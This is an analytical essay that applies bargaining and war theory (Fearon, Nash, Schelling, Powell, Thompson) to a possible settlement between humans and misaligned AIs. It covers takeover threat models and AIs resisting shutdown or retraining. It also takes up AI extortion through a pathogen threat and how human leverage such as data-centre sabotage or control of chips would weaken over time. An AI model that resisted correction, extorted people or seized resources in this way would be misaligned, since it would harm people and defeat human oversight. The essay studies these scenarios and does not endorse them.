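# The share humans could win in a bargained settlement with AIs, and how it would shrink over time

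## The claim that AIs would settle with humans, and what it assumes

A bargained settlement between humans and AIs would be an agreement, open or tacit, that divides resources and rights between them without a fight. The idea is part of the debate about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from their builders'. Many writers expect a capable enough system to take over, because it would want the energy, land and computing hardware that humans were using, and would push them aside or kill them to get it. A smaller group thinks such AIs would more likely make a deal, because fighting is destructive and a deal can leave both sides better off. Both groups are discussing AI actors, meaning systems that pursue their own goals and can bargain, hold resources or fight.

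Matthew Barnett, who later started the AI company Mechanize, has defended the optimistic view for years. He set it out in April 2024 in comments on a forum post, Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because taking power from humans would help with such a wide range of goals that an AI with almost any misaligned goal would try it. Barnett answered that this proves too much, because large countries also have goals that differ from everyone else's, and most of them are not trying to conquer the world. On his reading of social science, powerful groups hold back less out of conscience than because a takeover may fail, would destroy things the winner wanted to own, and would usually gain them less than trade.

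Barnett also offered two thought experiments. In one, some people are genetically engineered to be far cleverer than the rest. In the other, engineers copy human minds onto computers and the copies outgrow everyone else. Most people he asks expect trade and compromise in both cases. When he asks why AIs should be different, they tend to reply that the engineered people and the copies would share human values. Barnett answers that economic models of war do not rely on shared values. People in these models are commonly indifferent to strangers, yet war is not the normal state of affairs. Dung was not persuaded, arguing that a single human agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else probably would try to seize control. The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on how much power is "enough" and on what an agent with that much power would still lose in a fight.

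Like Barnett, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* concludes that subjugation or extermination is unlikely, based on evolutionary biology and game theory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) turns the thesis into a proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts, so that they have something to gain from dealing openly. In more recent comments, Barnett still predicts peaceful coexistence but grants a small but credible risk that humans go extinct.

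### A fight as a costly lottery

The social science behind the thesis goes back to the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" why states ever fight, given that both lose something by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's model to AIs. When he posted the paper's introduction on a forum, Goldstein wrote that an online exchange between Barnett and another commenter, Wei Dai, had partly inspired it.

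In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. They can agree to divide it, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the fight has not destroyed. In Goldstein's example, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side can then expect 40% of the pot on average from fighting, which makes 80% between them. A peaceful division shares out the full 100%, so some division gives both sides more than they could expect from fighting. If the odds are instead 30 to 70, the two sides can expect 24% and 56%, which again total 80%, so the odds affect how much each side gets but do not remove the gain from peace.

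A lawsuit works much the same way. Say a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill of $100,000. Both think the court is equally likely to rule either way, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000 in fees. On average, the builder would gain $40,000 from a trial (half the bill, minus fees) and the homeowner would lose $60,000 (half the bill, plus fees). Those figures are the *disagreement point*, what each side can expect if they don't settle. Any payment between $40,000 and $60,000 is better for both of them than going to court. This *bargaining range* is $20,000 wide, which is the total they save in fees by settling.

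*Leverage* is the ability to make the other side worse off if it refuses to settle. If the homeowner can raise the builder's fees to $30,000 by filing motions, the builder will accept as little as $20,000, even though neither side's chances in court have changed.

Bargaining can also fail because of the *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep the deal. If the homeowner offers $50,000 in yearly instalments for dropping the case today, a builder who expects the money to stop after the first year will go to trial, even though both would have been better off if the full $50,000 were paid. Litigants can usually avoid this problem because a judge will enforce a signed settlement. States have no judge above them, and it isn't obvious who would enforce an agreement between humans and AI actors strong enough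 to defy human courts.

### What the model takes for granted

The claim first assumes that there are two parties. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, treats "humans" and "AIs" as one player each, just as models of international conflict treat countries. Salib and Goldstein think this may hardly be a simplification for AIs, because millions of copies of one system, with identical goals and the means to coordinate, would act like one decision-maker. It is harder to defend for humans, since nobody has the authority to sign an agreement for humanity. Barnett also questions whether AIs would act as one player. He notes that one could pick out a set of people who together hold more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take the rest if they united. They don't, largely because they are not coordinated as a group, and AIs might not be either. A world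 of rival AI factions, some of them allied with humans, would need a more complicated model.

The parties' goals must also conflict, though they need not be opposites. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. The owner would prefer a replacement that overlaps by 80%, so the owner has reason to shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Partial conflict of this kind leaves plenty of room for a deal.

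An agent that wants to fight for its own sake leaves much less room for a settlement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes two such agents. A spiteful agent values the other side's losses for their own sake, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. If such an agent doesn't see itself as worse off for fighting, there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to conflict. Clifton thinks the pure cases are unlikely. Milder versions would still narrow the bargaining range, and he suggests that training could produce them, for instance by rewarding agents for how far they finish ahead of their opponents.

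The most important assumption is that the AIs could win a fight, but only with some losses. This is why Goldstein, and later Salib and Goldstein, confine their models to a middle range of AI power. Humans can reliably control systems below that range, however badly the goals clash, so they don't have to bargain with them. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, a model from 2023 that its operators could switch off at once. Systems above the range could reliably overpower humanity, might need nothing from humans, and would run no risk by attacking. Goldstein compares them to people stepping on an anthill, a case where a model of strategic conflict isn't useful. Systems in the middle have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but an all-out fight could go badly for them.

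According to Salib and Goldstein, the middle range of AI power extends very far upward, so an AI could be much stronger than humanity and still have reason to avoid a war. Before it could ignore what it would lose in a war, it would have to be almost certain of winning and able to make weapons for almost nothing. The weapons would have to kill or disable humans without damaging the world's resources. They would also have to work too fast for humans to destroy those resources themselves, as retreating armies have burned their own crops to deny them to the enemy. Salib and Goldstein add that trade with humans might stay profitable even for AIs that were better than humans at everything.

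This is a decent argument that AIs would settle with humans, but a much weaker argument that humans would get good terms, because the losses from fighting shrink gradually as the gap in power widens. Suppose an AI is sure to win a war that would destroy one ten-thousandth of the disputed resources. It still has a reason to settle, but no reason to concede more than that one ten-thousandth.

### Whether there would be war, and what peace would give humans

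Most of the argument so far has been about whether war would happen. Replying to Barnett under Leong's post, Wei Dai pointed out that scholars have not agreed on what causes wars among humans, and described one way a war with AIs could easily start. Suppose the AIs think they would win with 99% probability, while humans put their own chances at 50%. If the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, as in Goldstein's example, the AIs will accept no less than about 79% of the total, and humans no less than 40%. These shares add up to 119%, so no division can satisfy both sides.

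Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no earlier war to learn from. He also expects commitment problems, chiefly because the AIs would keep getting stronger after any deal. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes things worse because it treats AIs as property that the owner may delete, which gives each side a reason to attack the other. The model Barnett relies on shows that some deal would be better for both sides than war, but whether they reach it depends on what they know and whether they can believe each other.

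Even if humans and AIs reach a settlement, the humans' share could be small. In the lawsuit over $100,000, if the builder has a 95% chance of winning and each side's fees are only $1,000, a trial would on average gain the builder $94,000 and cost the homeowner $96,000. Sensible people would settle for an amount between those figures, leaving the homeowner with $4,000 to $6,000. Settling is also rational for both sides when the odds are even and the fees are higher, but the homeowner then keeps $40,000 to $60,000.

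The *human share*, *h*, is the fraction of the disputed resources that humans keep under a settlement, with the AIs holding the rest. Barnett does not claim that *h* would be large. In the 2024 thread he distinguished a world in which AIs keep humans poor and oppressed from one in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well in absolute terms and are generally safe from mistreatment. He called the second world "more-or-less the default outcome" and said he was fine with it. His position is coherent, since 1% of a vastly larger economy could support a very good life. But it assumes that the economy grows that much and that humans keep their 1%, and the fact that war is wasteful does not guarantee either.

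In the bargaining model, a settlement makes both sides better off than a fight would, but it may leave one of them far worse off than it was before the dispute began. Humans currently own nearly everything, so they have a lot to lose. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this point in the comments on Barnett's proposal. He imagined an AI that stands to gain from a pandemic. Often, Byrnes argued, such an AI could not threaten humans openly and would release the pathogen in secret. If it could make the threat, it might offer to hold back in return for, say, a doubling of its wealth. Humans would gladly pay, and both sides would prefer this to the pandemic, so the deal qualifies as a negotiated solution, though Byrnes noted that it is usually called extortion.

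If the model is right, the human share in a peaceful settlement depends mainly on how much humans could expect to get from a fight and how much the AIs would lose in one. If the AIs would probably win without losing much, both amounts are small and should fall as the AIs grow stronger, so the model predicts a small human share that shrinks over time. Cases in which a weaker party kept good terms long after losing the power to defend them would be evidence against this prediction.

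## How the capacity to inflict costs sets each side's share

Treat the disputed resources as a pot of size 1. Let *p* be the probability that the AIs would win a fight, and *d* the fraction of the pot that the fight would destroy. The winner takes what is left, so the AIs can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These expected payoffs set limits on the human share of a settlement. The political scientist Robert Powell uses this model in *War as a Commitment Problem* for two states bargaining over territory.

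Humans will turn down any share worth less to them than a fight, so *h* must be at least (1 − p)(1 − d). The AIs will refuse to keep less than p(1 − d). They keep 1 − h, so *h* can be at most 1 − p(1 − d). Together:

(1 − p)(1 − d) ≤ h ≤ 1 − p(1 − d)

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one leaves only *d*, the fraction a fight would destroy. The bargaining range is therefore *d* wide, and *p* only moves the range up or down.

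If AIs would win a fight 99 times out of 100, and the fight would destroy 5% of the pot, then by fighting humans can expect 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95% of the pot, and the AIs can expect 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05%. The human share in a settlement can therefore fall anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. At the top of that range, one percentage point comes from the small chance that humans would win, and the other 4.95 points come from damage that the AIs would avoid by settling.

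As *p* approaches 1, the lower limit goes to zero and the upper limit goes to *d*. Even if the AIs were sure to win, they could therefore still be better off giving humans a share to avoid a fight. But they might not have to give anything, because humans who were sure to lose would expect nothing from fighting and should accept almost any offer.

The same arithmetic implies that humans should hand over nearly everything without a fight. They own almost the whole pot today, and if they concede 94.05% of it, they keep 5.95%, which is six times what they could expect from war. Powell proves more generally that when both sides know *p* and *d*, the side under threat always prefers to concede enough to avoid war, however much that is. He regards this as a reason to distrust the model as an account of history. In 1939, for example, the British government became surer of what Hitler wanted and also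 more willing to fight him. Powell traces many such wars to promises that nobody could rely on, so the range is best read as the deals worth taking if both sides would keep them.

When the range of acceptable shares is narrow, the two sides also need to be able to divide the pot finely. If they could only divide it into tenths, no share would fall between 0.95% and 5.95%, so they might fight. Fearon doubted that this happens often, since parties can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. A 3% chance of winning the whole pot would fall within the range for humans, although the AIs would have to honour the draw if humans won.

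### Separate costs for each side

In the model with *d*, a war does no harm beyond shrinking the prize. Real wars also cost people things that nobody was bargaining over, their lives above all. To allow for this, Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives each side its own cost of fighting. Call these costs c_H for humans and c_A for the AIs, and measure both as fractions of the pot. Humans then expect (1 − p) − c_H from a war and the AIs expect p − c_A, which gives:

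(1 − p) − c_H ≤ h ≤ (1 − p) + c_A

The earlier formula is a special case, with c_A equal to pd and c_H equal to (1 − p)d. In the example, the AIs' expected loss from war is 4.95% of the pot and humans' is 0.05%. The human figure is far too low, because it counts only damage to the resources humans would get in the one case in a hundred where they win. If a war would kill a large part of humanity, c_H could be bigger than the entire pot, and the lower limit would be far below zero. Humans would then give up all the disputed resources, and other things as well, to avoid the war.

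Costs in this model are relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from a war have high costs even if neither would suffer much damage. More important for humans, even heavy damage is a low cost to AIs with much to gain. If humans could destroy $1 trillion worth of data centres in a war over $20 trillion, c_A would be 5%. In a war over $1,000 trillion, the same damage would make c_A 0.1%.

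The harm that humans can do to the AIs affects only the upper limit of the bargaining range, which is the largest share the AIs would give up for peace. The lower limit is the smallest share humans would accept. It depends on their chance of winning a war and on how badly the war would hurt them, so better protection for people would raise it. Whether humans gain anything from a higher upper limit depends on how the two sides pick a point in the range.

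### Who names the terms

If the AIs can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they will offer the lower limit or slightly more, and humans will accept. In the running example, humans get 0.95%, and they would still get 0.95% if they found a way to double the cost of war to the AIs.

The lawsuit over the unpaid $100,000 bill works the same way. The homeowner's motions lower the minimum the builder would accept from $40,000 to $20,000. If the builder makes the only offer, he will still demand $60,000, because a trial would cost the homeowner that much with or without the motions. If they split the difference, the payment falls from $50,000 to $40,000. The homeowner saves the full $20,000 only if he can set the terms himself.

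*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), argues that the advantage goes to whoever can visibly give up the freedom to retreat. At any point inside the bargaining range, at least one side would retreat if pressed, and both sides know this. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying. If the seller knows about the bet and cannot get it cancelled, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

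Committing to terms in advance doesn't require strength, and Schelling thought weakness often helped. A negotiator whose legislature has fixed the terms and adjourned is hard to pressure into concessions. Humans could try something similar, although an AI that could show others its own code might commit more convincingly than any legislature. If both sides commit at the same time to incompatible terms, there is no deal, and for humans and AIs the result might be war.

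Without such a commitment, an ultimatum is often a bluff. Suppose the AIs announce that humans can have 1% or face war, and humans answer that they want 3%. The AIs can now have 97% peacefully or an expected 94.05% by fighting, so they should take the 97% unless they have bound themselves to fight. For this reason, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, doubt that bargainers can usually commit to their final offers.

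The best-known rule for the case where neither side can dictate terms comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Take each side's gain over its disagreement point, multiply the two gains together, and choose the division that makes the product largest. If both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, the answer is the middle of the range:

h = (1 − p) + (c_A − c_H)/2

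In the example, humans get 3.45%. Selfish bargainers can arrive at the rule, even though it can look like an appeal to fairness. Binmore and colleagues describe two people who take turns making offers, with some risk that each refusal will end the talks for good. As that risk becomes very small, the bargainers' agreement approaches Nash's solution.

An equal split of the gains is probably generous to humans. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each of whom knows exactly what the other wants. Humans facing AIs strong enough to threaten them would be unlikely to match them in skill, and might have little idea what they wanted. To allow for unequal bargainers, write β for the fraction of the gains from peace that humans manage to secure:

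h = (1 − p) − (1 − β)c_H + βc_A

Under Nash's split, β is one half, and if the AIs make a final offer, it is zero. If humans secured a tenth of the gains, their share in the example would be 1.45%.

Impatience lowers β. If two otherwise equal bargainers exchange offers quickly and agree in order to avoid delay, a side that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets one third of the pot. AIs that don't age may be the more patient side, unless they are in a hurry to act before humans retrain them. Fear of ending up with nothing has a similar effect. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar and will get nothing if they disagree. If one needs four times as much money to be twice as happy, while the other's satisfaction rises in proportion to the money, the first is more cautious and gets a third under Nash's rule. Humans need a minimum to live on, so they would probably be the cautious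 ones in bargaining over very small shares.

### Choosing a threat

The analysis so far assumes that the costs of a fight are fixed in advance. In practice each side has some choice about what it will do if talks fail, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover that choice. Each side first announces a threat, which it must carry out if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. The sides then bargain and reach Nash's solution for that disagreement point.

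In the formula above, the human share rises with c_A − c_H. Leaving aside any effect on who would win, humans should therefore choose the threat that maximizes this difference, and the AIs should choose the one that minimizes it. Nash proved that this game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

The most destructive threat is often not the best one. Suppose humans could add a campaign of sabotage to the war in the running example, costing the AIs another 6% of the pot and humans another 2%. Threatening it would raise the human share by two percentage points. Threatening a more drastic campaign that cost the AIs another 10% and humans another 12% would lower the human share by one point, because humans would be more eager than the AIs to avoid it.

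The same calculation applies to threats by the AIs. Suppose the AIs could release the pathogen in Byrnes's extortion example at almost no cost to themselves, and humans would give up 6% of the pot to avoid it. The threat would cut the human share by three points, from 3.45% to 0.45%, even though the pathogen would not win the AIs any resources or improve their odds in a war. More generally, humans get more than 1 − p under the equal split only if a war would cost the AIs more than it would cost humans. If the costs are equal, they cancel and humans get 1 − p, however destructive the war would be.

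All this assumes that the threats are binding. Once talks had failed, humans would have no reason to carry out sabotage that lost them 2% of the pot and gained them nothing, and the AIs would know it. Schelling's 1956 essay is largely about this difficulty. One of his remedies is to hand the decision to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat. Another is to stake one's own reputation on it, which works best for a party that expects many more disputes. After a single conflict over most of the world's resources, a reputation for keeping one's word might be of little use.

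### Hurting without winning

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* separates the power to take things by force from the power to hurt. The power to take things is relative, since whatever raises the AIs' chance of victory lowers the humans' chance. But one side's power to hurt doesn't reduce the other's, so two enemies can both be able to hurt each other terribly. Writing during the Cold War, Schelling observed that nobody thought the Russians could take Hawaii or Chicago from the United States, but nobody doubted that they might destroy people and buildings there.

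For most of history, an army had to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population. Schelling thought nuclear weapons had changed this, because a country could now devastate another without first defeating its forces. In the notation used here, *p* can be close to 1 while c_A is still large. Whether humans have comparable means against AIs is a factual question outside the model.

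The power to hurt helps in bargaining only if the other side expects the harm and can avoid it by giving way. If the AIs thought that humans would go on sabotaging data centres after a settlement, they would have no reason to make concessions to get one. The threatening side also has to know what its opponent cares about. Schelling notes that threatening a collision to claim the road won't work against a vehicle with nobody in it. An AI with copies of itself elsewhere might be similarly indifferent to losing a particular data centre.

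Branislav Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) models the distinction formally. Two states divide a stream of income and take turns proposing a new division. Whenever one rejects an offer, they can fight for a round before the next offer. Fighting does damage, but neither side can conquer the other. A state's worst possible settlement depends on how well it can bear the other's attacks, and its best depends on how much damage it can do.

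Suppose humans receive 90 of every 100 units of income and the AIs 10. By fighting, the AIs can push humans down to 30, and humans can push the AIs down to 5. If both sides are equally patient and care almost as much about the future as the present, then under Slantchev's formulas a settlement could give humans anything from 60 to 92.5. If humans protected themselves well enough to keep 50 during a fight, the bottom of the range would rise to 70. If humans could push the AIs down to zero, the top would rise to 95. Humans do much better here than in the model with *p* and *d* because the AIs here can hurt them but cannot take what they have.

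Because so many settlements are possible, the two sides may also fight for a while even if they know everything about each other. Each keeps fighting because it expects to get its worst terms if it stops. Slantchev partly explains the Vietnam War this way. North Vietnam could not defeat the United States outright, but it could keep killing American soldiers until the American public would no longer accept the losses.

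His discussion of Kosovo in 1999 is closer to the case of a side certain to lose. He argues that NATO would have lost many soldiers even in a ground invasion that was sure to succeed, and that the prospect of those losses would have given the Yugoslav government bargaining power. NATO fought from the air instead, and Yugoslavia had almost no way to hit back. Strong AIs would have the same reason to look for ways of fighting that limited their own losses.

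One of Slantchev's illustrative cases shows how little a threat of heavy losses may achieve. In the summer of 1945 Japan still had more than two million men under arms. Its army leaders did not expect to win, but they hoped to make an invasion so bloody that the Allies would offer better terms. Credible estimates of American casualties for the island of Kyushu alone ranged from 63,000 to 100,000. The Allies were prepared to accept losses on that scale and refused to negotiate. Slantchev thinks Japan's leaders gave up mainly because the Soviet Union entered the war and quickly broke their army in Manchuria, which destroyed their confidence that they could inflict enough damage. He gives the atomic bombs a smaller role than many accounts do.

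### When the option of fighting changes nothing

Nash's formula treats war as the outcome if talks fail, but talks can also drag on while everyone keeps what they have. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes between bargainers who want to settle because they are impatient and those who fear that talks will break down. The right disagreement point differs between the two, and for impatient bargainers it is what each side gets while the talks continue. Walking out to do something else is then an *outside option*, which affects the split only if it is better than what its holder would get by bargaining.

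Suppose two equally patient people are dividing $100, and neither gets anything until they agree. They settle on $50 each. Now suppose one of them can leave and collect $30 elsewhere. The split stays at $50 each, because she wouldn't give up $50 to get $30. Nash's rule would instead give her $65 if we treated the $30 as her disagreement point. If she could collect $70 elsewhere, her threat to leave would be credible, and the other person would have to offer her $70, but no more, and would keep $30.

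*Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) applies this reasoning to war. Suppose humans hold 95% of the pot and the AIs hold 5%. If the AIs could expect only 3% from a war, they would have no credible threat, and humans would keep their 95%. Making war even worse for the AIs would not increase the humans' share. If the AIs could expect 94.05%, humans would have to offer them that much but no more, and would keep 5.95%, the top of the range. The AIs would gain nothing by holding out, because they would have only 5% for each extra round, and humans would have no reason to improve an offer that already matched the value of war.

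In effect, the side that is content with the status quo gets to make the take-it-or-leave-it offer, even if it is much weaker. In Powell's full model, neither side knows exactly how costly a war would be for the other. Humans would then be tempted to offer a little less than the AIs might require, at some risk of war.

This is the most encouraging result for humans in the static theory, but it is fragile because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the status quo holds during the talks, so the AIs cannot take resources in the meantime. The second is that neither side can leave without first hearing an offer from the other, which always gives the other side a chance to save the deal. The survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that if a bargainer can leave as soon as its own offer is refused, there are several equilibria, and in some of them it can credibly threaten that an offer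 is final. AIs able to attack within seconds of a refusal would not have to wait for a human counteroffer.

### How much share a given amount of harm is worth

The procedure matters a great deal, as the running example shows with *p* at 0.99 and *d* at 0.05:

| How the two sides settle | Human share | Added share if war cost the AIs one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 0.95% | None |
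| Nash's equal split, with war as the disagreement point | 3.45% | Half a point |
| Humans make the final offer, or war is an outside option that the AIs prefer to the status quo | 5.95% | One point |

The idea that each side's share follows its capacity to inflict costs is therefore most accurate as a claim about the most that side could get. AIs that care only about their own share and know their odds would go to war rather than leave humans more than (1 − p) + c_A. If humans have almost no chance of winning, nearly all of that maximum comes from the harm they could do to the AIs.

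The idea is much rougher as a prediction of what humans would actually get. Under an equal split, humans' share depends on how much more a war would hurt the AIs than it would hurt humans, and a war that threatened human survival could easily make that difference negative. The ability to destroy 5% of the pot could be worth nearly 5% of it to humans who were certain to lose, or nothing if the AIs had found a way to make their first offer final.

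## What humans could destroy or withhold, and for how long

The most that AIs would concede for peace depends largely on how much harm humans could do them. At present humans could do a great deal, because AI systems need chips, power stations and repair crews that people supply. Humans could destroy or switch off some of this equipment, refuse to work on it, or take their business to a different AI.

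### Destroying resources

AIs that won a war would want to take over working data centres, chip factories and power lines, so humans could make victory worth less by destroying them. But people need most of these things too, so a government that had already lost would have little reason to carry out a threat to destroy them.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would destroy resources automatically if AIs took over. The name comes from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons on its own after the country's leaders were dead. An automatic system would remove the risk that humans lose their nerve, but it could go off by mistake. Humans would also have to tell the AIs enough about it to make the threat believable, but not enough to let them disable it.

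Data centres are a better target than farmland or ports, because losing them would usually hurt AIs more than people. But the threat of destroying them weakens as AIs spread out and learn to rebuild. Suppose humans could destroy a tenth of the AIs' computing power, and the AIs could replace it in two years. AIs planning a century ahead would lose about 0.2% of the computing they expected to have over that time, ignoring any missed growth. If rebuilding took twenty years because nobody would make the chips, they would lose 2%. The value of the threat to humans therefore depends on how much the AIs need people to repair the damage.

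### Withholding labour and know-how

If people stopped working for AIs, the AIs would lose repairs first and new chips later. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks stay. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

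A threat to strike is more credible than a threat of sabotage, because strikers mainly lose their wages. They would have to be selective, since many of the crews that power data centres also heat homes, and they would have to stay united. Cotra guesses that AIs currently need the work of tens of millions of people. Even 40 million is only about one person in 200, so AIs could manage without most of humanity if they could hire or threaten the right workers. Cotra worries most about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, when a small group of defectors would be enough to keep the AIs running.

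Know-how would probably lose its value before labour does. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through ordinary people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. Expert engineers would then have no special leverage, and a strike would work only if untrained people joined in.

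### Controlling power, chips and factories

Humans can stop a data centre without damaging it by cutting off its electricity. Cutting off the supply of new chips works more slowly, since AIs could go on using the ones they have, but it would keep them from multiplying. Both measures suit bargaining well because humans can reverse them, which gives the AIs a reason to make concessions in return for getting the supply back.

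When humans switch AIs off, they also lose the work those AIs were doing for them. A shutdown would be a nuisance for a company that uses AI to answer customer emails, but a long one would kill people if AIs ran hospitals, payments and food distribution. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) describes a late stage at which every country relies entirely on an automated military. A government at that stage would disarm itself by switching off its AIs.

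Cotra calls TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, the bottleneck in making AI chips. Because one company makes so many of the chips, a few governments could cut off the supply, but AIs would also need to capture fewer places. Human control would end once AIs had power stations and factories that people couldn't enter or shut down. That control would weaken earlier if even one country kept its AIs running in return for a share of the profits.

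### Moving assets to a rival AI

If several AIs with different goals control different places or industries, people can move their money, equipment and skills from one to another. The AI they leave loses their future output and its rival gains it. The threat to leave is more believable than the others because people who leave for better terms benefit from doing so. But it does little for someone who owns a mine or a farm, and it ends if the AIs agree not to compete or if one of them becomes strong enough to control the rest.

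### Thompson's model of a weakening humanity

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson combines several of these threats in one model. He imagines a superintelligent AI that is indifferent to human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson then removes humans' means of protecting themselves, one at a time.

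At the start, the AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and humans can still punish theft. They can take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on the AI's electricity, but they will do so only if that costs less than tolerating the theft. Suppose the zinc is worth $10 million. If enforcement costs $4 million and the penalty is harsh enough, the AI buys the zinc. If enforcement costs $15 million, the AI steals it because humans will let the theft go. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because eliminating it would be too expensive. But an AI might be able to split one large theft into thousands of small ones, so the tolerated thefts could add up to a large loss.

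Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. The game now repeats every period, which we can take to be a year. The AI can steal everything, or it can *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory for good. The AI will skim if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here *S* is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, and *s* is what it gets in each later year, when people have moved production away. *T* is what it gets in each year of skimming. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives to next year's zinc relative to this year's. If the AI takes everything, it gains S − T this year and loses T − s in every later year. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The condition holds when skimming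 is worth at least as much as taking everything.

Say humans produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI can steal all 100 now and get 20 a year afterwards, or it can skim 60 every year. The condition becomes 80δ ≥ 40, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. For an AI with a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 600 tonnes and stealing 280. For a very impatient AI with a δ of 0.3, skimming is worth about 86 tonnes and stealing about 109.

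The threat to leave works only if the rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but neither is guaranteed. The commitment problem also applies to the rival, which could promise to take little and then take everything once the equipment had arrived.

In the third version, humans have nowhere to go and no moves left, because one AI dominates or the rivals have colluded. The AI can still choose to tax them instead of taking everything, and the same inequality applies, with *T* as the yearly tax. Here *s* is low because people who expect to lose everything produce little. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country benefits from keeping it productive. Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough for this because they have no natural lifespan, although an AI that expects a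 newer model to replace it within two years may not be.

The inequality shows when an AI would rather tax than steal, but not how much the tax would leave humans. If people kept producing 100 tonnes as long as they could keep 25, the AI would take 75. The condition then holds for any δ above about 0.31, and an AI with a δ of 0.99 would still take 75. Humans would get more only if leaving them more led them to produce more. Thompson thinks this could lead an AI to bind itself to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, because people invest more when they expect to keep some of the proceeds.

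Thompson also accepts that the model covers slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. So when he concludes that humans would probably avoid catastrophe under a patient AI, he is using "catastrophe" in a narrow sense that excludes this kind of slavery.

The last version is a single encounter, so the AI has no future income to protect. Thompson adapts it from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans first decide how much zinc to produce, and they make only enough for themselves because the AI would steal a large surplus. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. If it values the trade at *E* and ignoring humans at *I*, and it discounts the later delivery by a factor β, it will pay when βE ≥ I. With *E* at 50 and *I* at 40, it pays if β is at least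 0.8 and otherwise leaves humans alone. Humans deliver as promised because the AI would otherwise seize what little they had.

This threat is believable because nobody wants to work hard to produce something that an AI will take. But Thompson's result is oddly favourable to humans. If the trade goes ahead, they receive the highest payoff in the model, the same as when they could punish the AI, even though he writes that their welfare worsens at every step. This is because he assumes that the AI can't force humans to work or take back what it has paid them. An AI strong enough to steal everything could presumably force them to work, and could also take back its payment unless it had paid in something like a vaccine formula. Thompson also ranks robbing impoverished humans above trade in the two middle versions of the model, but reverses that ranking in the last. If he had kept the earlier ranking,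 the AI would never have paid in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But patience protects humans only if the AI loses income when they stop producing. Suppose the AI can seize the mines and run them with robots, so that *s* is 80 instead of 20. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 75, δ would have to be at least 1.25, which is impossible. Whenever *s* is at least as large as *T*, patience cannot stop the AI from taking everything, and a more patient AI gains more by doing so.

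Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people through something like pollution, which humans could then pay it to stop. But humans could seemingly pay only with something the AI wanted, such as land or electricity, and wanting it would give the AI a reason to steal.

### Whether AIs would still want human work

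Thompson thinks AIs would keep wanting human output because of *comparative advantage*. Even an AI that mined zinc better than any human might have something more valuable to do, such as designing nanomachines, and so leave the mining to people. Salib and Goldstein explain the principle with a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant even though she is twice as fast.

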